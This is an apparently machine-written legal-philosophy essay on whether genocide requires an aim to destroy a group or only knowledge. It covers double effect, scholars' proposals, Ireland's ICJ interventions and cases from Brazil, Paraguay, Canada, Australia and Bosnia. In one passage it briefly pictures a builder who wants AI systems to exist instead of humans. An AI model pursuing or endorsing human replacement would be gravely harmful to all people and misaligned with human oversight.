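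One objection is that the minister took the people's fate into account. Let us say that his officials listed the dam's benefits and costs, including the end of the valley people, and that he weighed them and approved the whole package. It may seem that he decided on the destruction along with the electricity and therefore intended both. Some philosophers answer that people do not really decide on whole packages. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, thinks this answer gives up too much, because it abandons the idea that a decision is the rational conclusion of deliberation. Bratman instead denies that someone who decides on a package intends everything in it. Rozeboom agrees but thinks this view needs a better explanation of how intentions relate to decisions.

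Bratman's answer seems right for the minister, since after signing the paper he does not have to plan for the destruction, protect it or check that it has happened. His signature proves that he knew about the destruction and accepted it, which would matter a great deal on a knowledge-based reading, but a court using the purpose-based reading would need more than that.

### The problem of closeness

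The minister's case is fairly easy because his plan does not require anything to happen to the people. A plan that requires them to be out of the way is harder to judge. An official who wants to clear the valley for settlers might say that he only wanted the people gone, and would have been just as happy if they had lived on somewhere else. Taken literally, the test of failure supports him, since his plan would have succeeded as long as the valley was empty. But if he knew they had nowhere else to live, his defence sounds like a trick.

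Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and know it mainly from debates about the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains this doctrine as the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side-effect, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good end. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined a party of cave explorers with a stick of dynamite, trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the entrance. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot said that some effects are too close to what a person aims at to count as side-effects, but she gave no rule for deciding how close is too close.

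Bennett made the difficulty worse in lectures he gave in 1980. He pointed out that Terror Bomber only needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead, and only until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they all came back to life the day after the surrender. So even Terror Bomber, the standard example of someone who intends to kill, does not strictly need anyone to die.

**The strict answer** is that a person intends an effect only under the description that explains why it is useful to the plan. The official intends an empty valley, and Terror Bomber intends a demoralised enemy who believes that people have died. This answer is precise and follows the agent's actual reasoning, but it would let almost anyone escape a charge of genocide. A man who kills a people for their land usually needs only their absence, and would have gained as much if they had left. Apart from odd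 cases like the mining director's, only those who want the destruction for its own sake would clearly intend it. Courts could not accept this without giving up most of what they have said about motives and intermediate goals.

Broader answers count some effects as intended even though the plan could in theory do without them. Duff accepts this at least where one effect logically entails the other. Someone who hides a corpse intends to prevent its burial, because a burial would mean that the hiding had failed. Duff also considers counting two effects as inseparable when one could not happen without the other. A driver who tries to knock a policeman off his car into oncoming traffic intends to injure him seriously, since no one could fall like that unhurt.

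Duff disagrees with the formal accounts that Ashton applied. Duff thinks that the man who bombs a plane for the insurance money intends the passengers' deaths, because he intends to destroy the plane and everything in it. Duff says something similar about a pilot who flattens a whole town to destroy one factory, but not about a pilot who aims only at the factory and knows that some bombs will miss. On this reasoning, even the energy minister might count as intending the deaths if he flooded the valley while the people were trapped in it. If they had time to leave and died later of disease, their deaths would be a separate effect. Duff is unsure where to draw the line.

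A similar difficulty arises in German law. According to Ambos, *Absicht* (purpose) can include side-effects that a person regards as virtually certain and that are inseparable from what they want, but he says it does not include the destruction of a group as an unfortunate collateral consequence of conquest. A conqueror may also be virtually certain that the group will be destroyed, so the distinction depends on how closely the destruction is connected to the conquest.

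Quinn (1989) proposes a bolder solution in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. He asks whether the agent intended to do something to the victims that in fact harms them, rather than whether the agent intended the harm or something close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a distinction between direct and indirect agency. Terror Bomber deliberately involves the civilians in his plan and hopes to win through their involvement. It does not matter that he could have achieved his aim if they had only appeared to die. The official who clears the valley also has a plan for the people in it, which is to drive them out. The minister has no plan for them and could build his dam in the same way if the valley were uninhabited.

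Quinn's distinction sorts these cases as most people would, but it is hard to use in a genocide trial. He was explaining why some harmful acts are especially difficult to justify. He did not claim that the agent intends the harm, and his principle applies even when the harm is unintentional. A well-meaning official who forced a people to move, with no idea that the move would kill them, would fall on the same side of the line as Terror Bomber. But the Convention requires an intent to destroy, not just an intent to relocate. A court could compromise between the purpose-based and knowledge-based readings by covering those who deliberately do something to a group and know that it will destroy the group. An official who knew this about the relocation would then be guilty, and the minister would not. No international tribunal has adopted such a rule, and it would need a basis other than the word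 "intent".

### What counts as the same result

How close two effects are also depends on the wording of the law. Duff discusses the case of Steane, who was in Germany with his family when the Second World War began and made radio broadcasts for the Germans after they threatened him and his family. An English court convicted him of acts likely to assist the enemy "with intent to assist the enemy", but the appeal judges quashed the conviction because he might have intended only to save his family. Critics replied that someone who broadcast for money would then have to go free as well. Duff thinks the answer depends on what "assist" means. If it means improving the enemy's chances in the war, Steane could say that this was a side-effect. If it means doing the work the enemy wants done, he intended to assist them from the moment he agreed to speak.

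Whether a perpetrator intends to destroy a group also depends on what "destroy" means. The international courts have held that it means physical or biological destruction, while Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considers it enough for a perpetrator to aim at destroying the group's social existence. Suppose an official wants to scatter a people so thoroughly that they no longer form a community. Under the German definition, he wants to destroy them, so there is no need to ask whether their destruction is close enough to his aim to count as intended. Under the international definition, he can still say that he wanted to disperse them, not kill them.

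The excuse "I only wanted them replaced" is also ambiguous. The official may want settlers to prosper in the valley, or he may want settlers there *instead of* the people who live there now. If he only wants the settlers to prosper, he can still get what he wants when the two populations share the land. But if he wants one population instead of the other, his plan fails as long as the original people remain, so by Duff's logical test he intends their absence. Whether he also intends their destruction depends on whether he thinks they could live elsewhere. A people with only one territory may have nowhere else to go, and humanity certainly would have nowhere, which matters for a builder who wants AI systems to exist instead of humans.

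### Brazil and Paraguay

Governments have used the distinction between aims and by-products in their own defence. In 1967 a Brazilian prosecutor, Jader de Figueiredo Correia, investigated the state agency responsible for protecting the country's indigenous peoples. His report of about 7,000 pages described murder, poisoning, enslavement and the theft of land, often with the agency's participation. In February 1969 the British journalist Norman Lewis published a long article about these crimes, titled "Genocide". Later that year Brazil told the United Nations that the perpetrators had acted for exclusively economic reasons, to take possession of their victims' lands, and had therefore lacked the special malice or motivation that genocide requires.

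Brazil's version of the argument confuses motive with intent. By the standards of the later tribunals, wanting land is no defence for exterminating a people to get it. A better version is that the land-grabbers only needed the inhabitants to leave, which may have been true of some of them. But it fits badly with the best-known attack, on a village of the Cinta Larga people in 1963. Men working for a rubber company threw dynamite on the village from a small plane, and some of them later went in on foot to kill the survivors. Anyone who only wanted to use the village had no need to kill people who had already fled it.

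Even so, a killer who means to wipe out one village does not necessarily intend to destroy the people it belongs to, or a substantial part of them. Brazil's courts eventually took a broader view than its diplomats had. In 1996 a federal judge convicted five gold miners of genocide for killing sixteen Yanomami, many of them women and children, near the Venezuelan border. Brazil's highest court let the convictions stand in 2006. The Yanomami had been in a dispute with the miners over the miners' presence in the area, so the miners too could have pointed to an economic conflict.

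In 1974 the International League for the Rights of Man accused Paraguay's government of complicity in genocide against the Aché, hunter-gatherers in the country's eastern forests, where loggers and ranchers were moving in. It reported that armed parties had hunted the Aché, that captured children had been sold as servants, and that a reservation's administrators had withheld food and medicine. Paraguay's defence minister answered that there were victims and a victimiser, but that the third element of the crime, intent, was missing.

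This was a better legal answer than Brazil's because it denied the intent directly instead of inferring from a motive that there was none, but it was still only a denial. Anthropologists who later studied the Aché, including Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, disputed that the state had planned to exterminate them. Epidemics after contact with outsiders had caused a large share of the deaths. If the officials wanted to clear the forest and settle the Aché on a reservation, they could have done so without anyone dying. The deaths would then be a by-product, although the officials were deliberately acting on the Aché, not just building near them. Under Quinn's approach, this would count heavily against the officials. Withholding medicine from people already on the reservation is much harder to explain as part of clearing a forest.

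### Canada and the intent of a policy

The Canadian dispute concerned a state's conduct over more than a century, and hardly anyone accused a particular official. In June 2019 the National Inquiry into Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women and Girls published its final report and a separate legal analysis of genocide. The inquiry argued that a state can commit genocide through many acts and omissions over a long period, and that its intent may lie in its policies. In its view, Canada's stated reasons for these policies had changed over time, but the intention to destroy Indigenous peoples had stayed the same. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said he accepted the finding.

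The evidence of an aim is strongest for the residential schools, which separated Indigenous children from their families to assimilate them. Duncan Campbell Scott, the civil servant who ran the Department of Indian Affairs, told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that the government meant to continue until there was "not a single Indian in Canada that has not been absorbed". The policy would plainly have failed if Indigenous peoples had survived as separate peoples. When too few families sent their children voluntarily, the government made attendance compulsory, as Bratman's account would predict for someone pursuing an aim. But Scott was aiming at absorption, so the legal difficulty is less whether there was an aim than whether absorbing a people counts as destroying it.

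Unlike the harm done by the schools, most of the murders that led to the inquiry were committed by private individuals, and the state contributed largely through poor policing, poverty and neglect. No government programme depended on the women's deaths. To connect the murders with genocidal intent, the inquiry had to treat them as results of the same long-running policy as the schools. That argument strongly supports Canada's responsibility for the deaths but is weaker evidence of its purpose.

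Attributing an intent to a policy is also problematic when none of the officials who carried it out had that intent. An organisation can pursue an aim that few of its members share or even know about, but the ICJ holds a state responsible for genocide only if someone has committed it. The policy may help to prove what its designers intended. Accepting the policy's aim in place of their intent would change the law considerably.

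### Genocide without intent

In a 1987 essay on the colonisation of Australia, the Australian historian Tony Barta argued that historians should stop emphasising policy and intention in the concept of genocide, and look at relations between peoples and the outcomes of those relations. British governments repeatedly instructed their officials to protect the Aboriginal inhabitants. But the colonies depended on sheep and cattle, which needed the same land and water as Aboriginal communities did, so the settlers' way of life could not expand without destroying the Aboriginal one. Barta distinguished between a genocidal state, which sets out to destroy a people, and a genocidal society, which subjects a people to relentless destructive pressure even while its officials try to protect them.

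Barta's description fits the energy minister better than anything in the case law. The dam can destroy the valley people without anyone wanting them dead, and looking for a villain could distract from the economic arrangements that made the result almost inevitable. The usual objection is that Barta's description removes the mental element altogether. If relations and outcomes are enough for genocide, traders who unknowingly bring smallpox to an island may take part in one, and the word no longer distinguishes them from the organisers of the massacres in Rwanda. A criminal court could not use such a definition, because to convict a person it must establish what that person did wrong.

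Barta wanted to explain how a people came to be destroyed, and the objection does less damage to his explanation than to a proposed change in criminal law. Other writers on Australia have kept the mental element and tried to connect it with the structure he described. The historian Dirk Moses argued in 2000 that the economic conflict could produce exterminatory intentions at particular times and places, when Aboriginal resistance threatened the pastoral economy and settlers or officials decided to end the resistance for good. Lilienthal and Ahmad (2022), in *Criminal Intent and the Ruthless Risk-Taker*, approach the destruction of Australia's First Nations through the law of criminal intention and the role of foresight. Many colonists foresaw what would happen, and by the later nineteenth century people commonly spoke of the Aboriginal peoples as a dying race. People who say this while continuing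 to take the land have much the same state of mind as the energy minister who signs the plans for the dam.

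## The argument that knowledge should be enough

Several lawyers think the law of genocide should cover at least some people who know that a group will perish and do not want it to, but they disagree about which people. Most have in mind a soldier or policeman who takes part in an extermination campaign without sharing its aim. Few of their proposals would cover the energy minister who signs the plans for the dam.

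### Whom each reading would cover

The best-known proposal comes from Greenawalt's (1999) student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*. He argued that a person who commits genocidal acts while understanding what they will do to the group can be guilty as a principal, not just as a helper. Under his full test, which Ambos quotes, the person must have met the other requirements of the crime, "acted in furtherance of a campaign targeting members of a protected group", and known that the campaign's "goal or manifest effect" was the destruction of the group.

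The words "manifest effect" make this test fairly broad. Suppose a government drives a people into a desert to get them away from a disputed border. Nobody in the government wants them dead, but after a month everyone involved can see that the desert is killing them, and the convoys continue. Although the goal is to move the people, the manifest effect is to destroy them, so the test covers both the guards and the ministers who send the convoys. Quinn's distinction suggests a similar compromise. The test probably does not cover the energy minister, because he would flood the valley whoever lived there and is not targeting the members of any group.

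The Swiss lawyer Hans Vest developed the idea differently. A single killer can hardly ever destroy a group, so an intent to destroy one has to refer to something larger than his own act. In Ambos's account, Vest connects general intent with the individual act (*Einzeltat*) and the intent to destroy with the whole campaign (*Gesamttat*). On this view, a participant has genocidal intent once he is practically certain of what the campaign will do to the group. The British barrister John Jones had already argued that the intent to destroy belongs to the plan, and that a participant only has to intend his own act and know about the plan.

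Claus Kreß, a German professor whom Myanmar later chose to sit as a judge in its case before the International Court of Justice, also separates the collective level from the individual one. In the case he regards as typical, the campaign has the collective goal of destroying the group, but a low-level perpetrator does not have to share that goal. The perpetrator must know about the genocidal attack, but need only see the destruction of at least part of the group as a real possibility and accept it, a mental state known as *dolus eventualis*.

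Ambos sorts perpetrators by rank. For the "foot soldiers" of a campaign, who do the killing and are easily replaced, he thinks it is enough to know that the leaders aim to destroy the group. The leaders must have that aim themselves, and so must mid-level figures such as Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, because Ambos classes them with the planners. He drops Kreß's requirement about the result, arguing that an ordinary soldier cannot know whether the group will be destroyed and can only hope for it.

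The three theories lead to different verdicts when a campaign is about to fail. Suppose a militiaman kills villagers on orders. He knows that his leaders want to wipe out the group, and also that a foreign army will arrive tomorrow, before they can destroy any substantial part of it. Ambos would find him guilty because he knows his leaders' aim. Vest would acquit him because he is practically certain that the campaign will not succeed. For Kreß, the verdict would depend on whether he still thought success possible. Ambos's answer seems the best, because the militiaman's guilt should not depend on how the war is going.

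Two other scholars would lower the standard further. The Spanish criminal lawyer Alicia Gil Gil would find genocidal intent even in a killer who merely reconciles himself to his victim's death, provided that he firmly wants the further killings that would complete the group's destruction, or at least knows that his accomplices want them. Otto Triffterer, who taught criminal law in Salzburg, would in principle accept the same state of mind, called *dolus eventualis*, about the destruction of the group itself.

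Mohan (2025), in *Reframing Genocide*, proposes that courts look for intent in objective signs of a genocidal structure, without having to establish what any perpetrator was thinking. This might make it easier to recognise a genocide while it is still going on, but it does not settle which people inside the structure a criminal court should punish.

| Reading | People it would add | What they must know or foresee | Must anyone aim at the destruction? |
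|---|---|---|---|
| Greenawalt | Anyone who commits a genocidal act in a campaign targeting the group | That destruction is the campaign's goal or manifest effect | No |
| Vest | Participants in a genocidal campaign | What the whole campaign will do, with practical certainty | In practice, yes |
| Kreß | Low-level perpetrators | The genocidal attack, and the possibility that at least part of the group will perish | Yes |
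| Ambos | Low-level perpetrators | That the leaders aim at the destruction | Yes |
| Triffterer | Any perpetrator | The possibility that the group will perish | No |

Most of these proposals widen liability only for subordinates who continue to take part in a campaign they know someone is already directing at a group's destruction. If the leader does not have that aim either, his subordinates have no genocidal purpose to know about. A builder who heads a project is in the leader's position, so Ambos's theory would still require purpose, and Kreß's would not help a prosecutor much. Triffterer's standard could reach a leader who merely foresees the result. Greenawalt's could too, but only if the project counted as a campaign targeting a group.

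### Ireland's formula

Article 63 of the ICJ's Statute lets a state that has joined a treaty tell the court how it interprets that treaty in a dispute between other states. Ireland used this right in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 20 December 2024. Its *Declaration of Intervention by Ireland* (2024) argues that a perpetrator can commit genocide whatever his purpose, if he "knows or should know that the natural and probable consequence" of his acts is to destroy the group in whole or in part, or to contribute to its destruction, and "proceeds regardless".

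Ireland submitted the formula again on 6 January 2025 in South Africa's case against Israel over the war in Gaza. The Government of Ireland's *Declaration of Intervention by Ireland* (2025) differs on this point only in putting "or should know" in brackets.

Even in brackets, those words lower the standard a great deal. Suppose the energy minister has had the report on what happened to the neighbouring people for a year but never reads it. He does not know that the valley people will die out, but he should know, so the formula appears to cover him, which would make negligence enough for genocide. The phrase "proceeds regardless" fits badly with this, because nobody can disregard a danger he has not noticed. Ireland's lawyers may have meant recklessness, since elsewhere Ireland wrote of a perpetrator who is reckless. Even then, the destruction would only have to be probable, whereas Vest requires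 practical certainty.

Ireland also said that an individual's intent must normally relate to a wider destructive effort, since hardly anyone can expect to destroy a group alone. It made an exception for the most extreme cases, which would presumably include a person controlling a technology that could kill everyone.

Ireland's main reason was that the more probable a consequence is, the more likely the person foresaw it, and that if he foresaw it, he is more likely to have intended it. This closely follows Lord Scarman's speech in a 1986 English murder case about two striking miners who dropped concrete from a bridge onto a road and killed a taxi driver. Lord Scarman was explaining how a jury might infer intention from foresight, and he did not say that foresight was intention. In the Irish authority that the declaration cites, a 1985 case about shooting at police with intent to murder, the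 judges likewise treated foresight and recklessness as evidence, and insisted that a court must still find an actual intention to kill. Ireland's reasoning therefore supports inferring purpose, but not its further claim that a person can commit genocide "regardless of his or her purpose".

Its other authority was a loosely drafted phrase in the Akayesu judgment, "knew or should have known", which is a weak basis for a new standard.

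Ireland proposed a separate approach to the responsibility of states, as opposed to individuals. It described genocide as "both a crime and a tort", and argued that a court should not have to find that any official had special intent before it holds a state responsible. The court could instead look for a genocidal policy or plan, which it could infer from a pattern of violence if the group's destruction was the intended result or a foreseeable consequence. In Scottish Legal News' *Ireland files intervention in Israel genocide case*, the lawyer Michael Becker said that Ireland was not trying to rewrite the definition of genocide. He thought it was asking the court to derive intent from a state policy that either aims at a group's physical destruction or accepts it as foreseeable.

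The case for a looser standard is stronger for states, since a finding against a state sends nobody to prison. But if foreseeability is enough to establish the plan, and the plan in turn is enough for intent, a state can commit genocide without anyone having aimed at it. The ICJ would have to give up its rule that a state is responsible only if some person has committed the crime, which neither The Gambia nor Myanmar asked it to do.

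### The meaning of the word

Anyone who proposes a knowledge-based reading of "intent" has to show that the word can have that meaning, and Greenawalt does so fairly easily. Traditional common-law doctrine held that people intend whatever they know is practically certain to follow from their actions. In 1868 an English court convicted Barrett of murder for blowing up a prison wall to free two prisoners, although he did not want to hurt the people living nearby. In Minnesota, "with intent to" covers a person who "believes that the act, if successful, will cause that result". This would include the insurance bomber whose unreliable device will certainly kill everyone if it works.

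Judges also disagreed about the word "intent" in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), a case much like that of the broadcaster Steane. The defendants had called on munitions workers to stop making weapons because American weapons were being used against the Russian Revolution. They were charged with intending to hinder the war against Germany. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions, holding them answerable for the natural effects of what they did. In his dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that lawyers often use "intent" vaguely, to mean only knowledge of the consequences. But "when words are used exactly", he wrote, a person acts with intent to produce a consequence only if it is the aim of the deed.

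Both sides can cite Holmes. He confirms that "intent" had a broad legal meaning when delegates drafted the Genocide Convention, but he also gives a reason to think a careful drafter would have meant the narrow one. National lawmakers have since chosen different meanings. The American genocide statute requires a "specific intent to destroy", while the English Act of 2001 accepts knowledge.

Ireland thought the drafting history settled the matter, because in May 1948 a drafting committee voted against restoring the word "purpose" to the text. The vote does support Ireland's argument, but it does not by itself show whether the delegates disagreed with the word or thought another word already covered it. Even Greenawalt, who wanted the history to support him, found only a "vigorous and confused debate" that the delegates had not resolved when they adopted the Convention.

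Greenawalt also looked at Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944. Lemkin applied it to a wide range of German policies, including measures that made alcohol and pornography cheaper in occupied Poland, and he wanted to punish many people besides the planners. This suggests that he did not expect every guilty official to aim at a nation's destruction. Yet he defined genocide as a coordinated plan of actions "with the aim of annihilating the groups themselves". His view fits best with theories like those of Jones and Kreß, in which the campaign aims at destruction but individual participants may not share that aim.

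Article 22 of the ICC Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a definition by analogy. Ambos accepts this, but replies that judges may look to the structure and purpose of a definition when its wording is unclear. He also invokes the article against *dolus eventualis*, which he thinks no ordinary meaning of "intent" can include. But the article also requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Ambos and Greenawalt both argue that "intent to destroy" is ambiguous, and the more convincingly they argue this, the harder it becomes for an ICC judge to adopt their reading. They could answer that the rule applies only to doubts that remain after a court has tried every other method of interpretation. That is plausible, but an accused soldier could reasonably object that four decades of scholarship have not settled what "intent to destroy"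 means.

Article 22 does not bind the ICJ, which interprets the Convention as a treaty between states. In *Expanding the Limits of Genocidal Intent* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024), Adrián Agenjo relies on the rules for interpreting treaties. He argues that because the Convention exists to protect groups, courts should prefer the meaning that protects groups most. He would therefore find genocidal intent in anyone who takes part in a campaign knowing that its goal or effect is to annihilate the group. But the same definition also governs criminal trials. Applied without limit, his principle would favour Ireland's "should know" standard over his own test, because a negligence standard protects groups even more.

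### Blame, proof and the point of the crime

The moral argument does not depend on how "intent" is defined. If two officials each wipe out a people, both certain that they would, but only one wanted to, it is hard to explain why only that one should be guilty of genocide. Triffterer thought that, given the purpose of criminalizing genocide, it made no difference whether the perpetrator aimed at the group's destruction or merely accepted it. Ambos makes a more limited claim about subordinates. He thinks a soldier who knowingly carries out other people's plan to destroy a group shows the same contempt for the group as a soldier who shares their aim.

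Agenjo adds that criminal law should prevent harm and not punish people for what is in their minds. On this view, the special wrong of genocide is the destruction of a group, and the perpetrator's wishes are secondary. But the lone racist in Ambos's example can be guilty of genocide although the group survives. The harm he causes is the same as in an ordinary murder, so only his aim can make the killing genocide. Agenjo replies, in agreement with Gil Gil, that special intent works rather like intent in the law of attempt, by allowing courts to convict before the harm is complete.

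That answer suggests that an aim should be required while the destruction is still only a plan, but that knowledge should be enough once it is under way. This is probably the most attractive version of the knowledge-based reading. It still covers the lone racist, even though he may know he will fail, and it also covers the ministers who keep sending convoys into the desert. Its weakness is that the Convention uses a single word for both situations.

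Intention also makes a practical difference on Bratman's account, because someone who aims at a group's destruction will keep trying when a first attempt fails. He is therefore more dangerous to the group, which justifies intervening against him early. But that danger is a much weaker reason to think the energy minister deserves a lighter sentence once the valley people have died.

Several writers base their argument on the difficulty of proving intent. Fabijanić Gagro cites the lawyer Cherif Bassiouni, who complained before the first international genocide trials that special intent was too demanding for modern conflicts, which often leave no written evidence. She also cites the claim that the requirement has let many guilty people escape conviction. On prevention, Mohan argues that governments can easily deny an ongoing genocide when identifying it depends entirely on what individuals privately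 think. Agenjo objects to letting states defend themselves by citing "strategic intentions" such as military necessity or deterrence.

Some of these worries concern bad defences more than the purpose-based reading itself. A strategic goal does not excuse a government that exterminates a people to achieve it, and courts can examine what the accused did to test a claim that the destruction was only a by-product. Knowledge would still be much easier to prove in a bureaucracy. The energy minister signed off the list of costs, so he could never credibly deny that he knew. But a prosecutor might search his papers for years without finding an aim to destroy the group, because the minister had no such aim. In his case, a lower standard would change who is guilty rather than make guilt easier to prove.

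Defenders of the purpose-based reading mainly fear that genocide would lose its distinct character. Ambos shares this fear about leaders. He thinks that accepting knowledge as enough for everyone would gradually lead to treating ordinary crimes against humanity as genocide. But he thinks the crime's special gravity comes from the protection of certain groups from destruction, not from purpose. If that is right, a leader who knowingly destroys such a group has attacked what the prohibition of genocide protects, and Ambos needs another reason not to convict him of genocide. He mostly relies on the danger of politicised accusations. That danger is real, and Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, already complain that the ICJ has made genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

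A president who orders nuclear retaliation against a city may know that two or three small religious communities live only there. Ireland's formula could make him guilty of destroying each of them, and perhaps the nation he was fighting. Under Greenawalt's test he would not be guilty of destroying the communities, because nobody was targeting their members. Greenawalt's targeting requirement does much to keep genocide distinct, and a court that wanted to accept knowledge would be wise to retain it.

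### Whether aiding liability already covers them

Courts already convict people of aiding and abetting genocide when they knowingly help others commit it, even if they don't share the aim. Critics can therefore argue that the knowledge-based reading is unnecessary, at least for convicting subordinates who assist a leader with genocidal intent.

Ambos's own argument gives them some support. He describes low-level killers as no more than assistants, since their acts get their genocidal meaning from somebody else's plan, but he still proposes to convict them as principals. The difference can matter a great deal to the defendant, as Rwabukombe's two prison sentences show, and to survivors, who may find it absurd to call a man who shot a hundred of their neighbours an assistant.

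Ambos's division by rank also has an awkward consequence. A private who shoots prisoners knowing what his leaders want is a principal, but a senior official who arranges the trains with the same knowledge is at most an aider, because someone of his rank must himself aim to destroy the group. Ambos can reply that the official does not kill anyone himself. Still, it is odd to apply the stricter test to the person with more power to stop the killing.

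Aiding liability requires a principal to aid, a limit that matters more for people at the top. Ambos imagines a company that uses forced labourers from a protected group and works them under conditions that will destroy the group, because this maximises profit. The managers are aiding genocide if the government that supplies the labourers wants the group to die out. But if the government is also interested only in cheap labour, there is no principal with special intent, so the managers are not aiding genocide. Nor would anyone be aiding genocide in a project whose founders, engineers and investors all expected a group to disappear but did not want it to. Only a reading as broad as Greenawalt's or Ireland's would make them guilty of genocide.

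### How lawmakers write offences about foresight

They might still be guilty of another crime. The states that wrote the ICC Statute in 1998 included several offences that do not require an aim to cause the harm. For example, a general commits a war crime by launching an attack "in the knowledge that" it will cause incidental civilian deaths clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, even if he regrets those deaths.

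Extermination, a crime against humanity, is the crime most similar to genocide. The perpetrator must kill, or impose living conditions that kill, as part of a mass killing of civilians, and must know that his conduct is part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. He need not aim to destroy any group. Under the ICC's general rule on intent, knowing that the deaths will follow is enough.

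The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Milomir Stakić, a doctor who led the Serb authorities in the Bosnian municipality of Prijedor in 1992. The trial judges acquitted him of genocide because they did not find that he had aimed to destroy the Muslims as a group. They convicted him of extermination after finding that he had acted with at least *dolus eventualis*. He received a life sentence, which the appeal judges reduced to 40 years.

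The purpose-based reading did not let Stakić go free, but extermination has its own limits. The attack must be directed against a civilian population, which the Yugoslav tribunal took to mean that the population must be the primary object of the attack. The ICC Statute also requires a state or organisational policy to commit the attack. The government that drives a people into the desert would probably meet both conditions. The energy minister's policy is to build dams, and a court might well find that building them is not an attack.

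The wording of these offences is also evidence about genocide. In 1998 the same states copied the definition of genocide from the 1948 Convention without adding any reference to knowledge. A December 1999 draft of the Elements of Crimes included, for each genocidal act, an element about the accused's knowledge that the conduct would destroy the group. Ambos notes that the final version kept only the intent. Negotiators may have had many reasons for deleting the knowledge element, and their decision cannot show what delegates meant fifty years earlier. But it makes it harder to argue that the ICC's member states adopted a knowledge standard without saying so.

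A proposed definition of ecocide, the mass destruction of the environment, shows how drafters cover people who foresee harm. In June 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers convened by the campaigning Stop Ecocide Foundation published the text, hoping that states would add it to the ICC Statute. It covers "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage to the environment that is either widespread or long-term. The panel considered the ICC's general rule on intent too narrow, because companies and officials who ruin a river or a forest are seldom certain of the result and hardly ever want it. It therefore wrote a standard close to recklessness into the definition itself.

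The panel also had to avoid criminalizing everyone who approves a risky but useful project. Its definition treats an otherwise lawful act as "wanton" only if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. A court could therefore weigh the electricity a project was expected to produce against the loss of a valley. Special intent does not allow this weighing, because someone who aims to destroy a people cannot justify it by its benefits. If lawmakers replaced the environment with a protected group in the panel's text, the new offence would probably cover the energy minister, and they would have to decide whether the expected electricity could ever excuse him.

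## Inferring intent from conduct in the Bosnian and Croatian cases

People who set out to destroy a group rarely say so in a form that a court can use, so judges usually have to infer their aim from their conduct. The ICJ developed its rules for doing this in two cases about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In both cases it found that Serb forces had killed many members of a protected group, but it found an aim to destroy such a group only in the Srebrenica massacre.

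The two cases are easier to follow if Martin's three questions are kept separate: what intent means, how certain the court must be, and which inferences it may draw. For the energy minister who signs the plans for the dam, the outcome depends on the first question. If knowledge is enough, he will lose even under the strictest rules of evidence, but if intent means an aim, he should win even on the balance of probabilities.

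The ICJ spent little time on the meaning of intent, and the parties argued mainly about how certain the court had to be of it and when it could be inferred from conduct. In 2007 the court wrote that driving people out can be genocide only if the perpetrators act "with a view to the destruction of the group". Agenjo, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, reads both the Bosnian and Croatian judgments as adopting the purpose-based view.

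### What Bosnia had to prove

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued in March 1993, during the war, and the ICJ ruled almost fourteen years later in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). Bosnia accused Serbia of trying to destroy its non-Serbs, above all its Muslims, through the Bosnian Serb army and allied paramilitaries. The judges considered only the Muslims because, they said, a protected group must have an identity of its own, and "non-Serb" describes only what people are not.

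Bosnia argued that because it was suing over a broken treaty rather than prosecuting a crime, it had to show only that genocide was more likely than not. Serbia replied that such a grave charge required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The judges largely sided with Serbia. Relying on a 1949 case between Britain and Albania, they required evidence that was "fully conclusive" and said they had to be fully convinced. On the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, they required "a high level of certainty", which seems slightly lower.

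Bosnia's argument was better than this result suggests. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) describes states' obligations under the Convention as "not of a criminal nature". The strict standard therefore rests only on the gravity of the accusation, which could equally count against it, because clearing a guilty state is also worse when the wrong is grave.

The standard was also hard for Bosnia to meet because Serbia held some of the evidence. Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the judges to order Serbia to produce full copies, but they refused, saying Bosnia already had plenty of material from the Yugoslav tribunal. They noted Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions from the gaps, but never said what they concluded. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh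 criticised this in his dissent.

### Removal or destruction

The judges found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings in particular areas and detention camps across Bosnia, and most of the victims were Muslims. They also accepted that conditions in the camps were terrible. One former prisoner said that up to 2,500 men at Manjača shared ninety loaves of bread, and that most of them lost between 20 and 30 kilograms. But the judges did not find intent to destroy the group proven in any of these places.

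Bosnia answered that the intent became visible when all the places were considered together. Serb forces had treated Muslims in strikingly similar ways across many camps and towns, which suggested a common plan. Bosnia also had something like a written plan, the six "strategic goals" that the Bosnian Serb assembly had adopted in May 1992. The first goal was to separate from the other two ethnic communities as a state. The others concerned borders, corridors, the division of Sarajevo and access to the sea.

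The judges read these goals as a programme for taking territory and expelling people. They thought the Bosnian Serb leaders wanted a larger Serb state, which "did not necessarily require the destruction" of the Muslims. This reasoning resembles Duff's test of failure, since the leaders could have had their state if every Muslim had left alive. But it shows only that the leaders did not need to destroy the group. People often choose unnecessary means, and leaders who could have expelled everyone may still have decided to kill.

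The judges also considered the wider issue of "ethnic cleansing", a phrase that had become common during the war for using force or intimidation to clear an area of a particular group. The UN General Assembly had called it a form of genocide, but the judges held that the phrase has no legal significance of its own under the Convention. Driving a group out, even by force, is not the same as destroying it and does not automatically lead to its destruction. In 1948 the drafters had rejected a proposal to add forcing people to abandon their homes to the list of genocidal acts. Yet an expulsion can become genocide if the perpetrators use it to physically destroy the group, for instance by driving people to a place where they cannot live. It can also be evidence of what the perpetrators intended by other acts.

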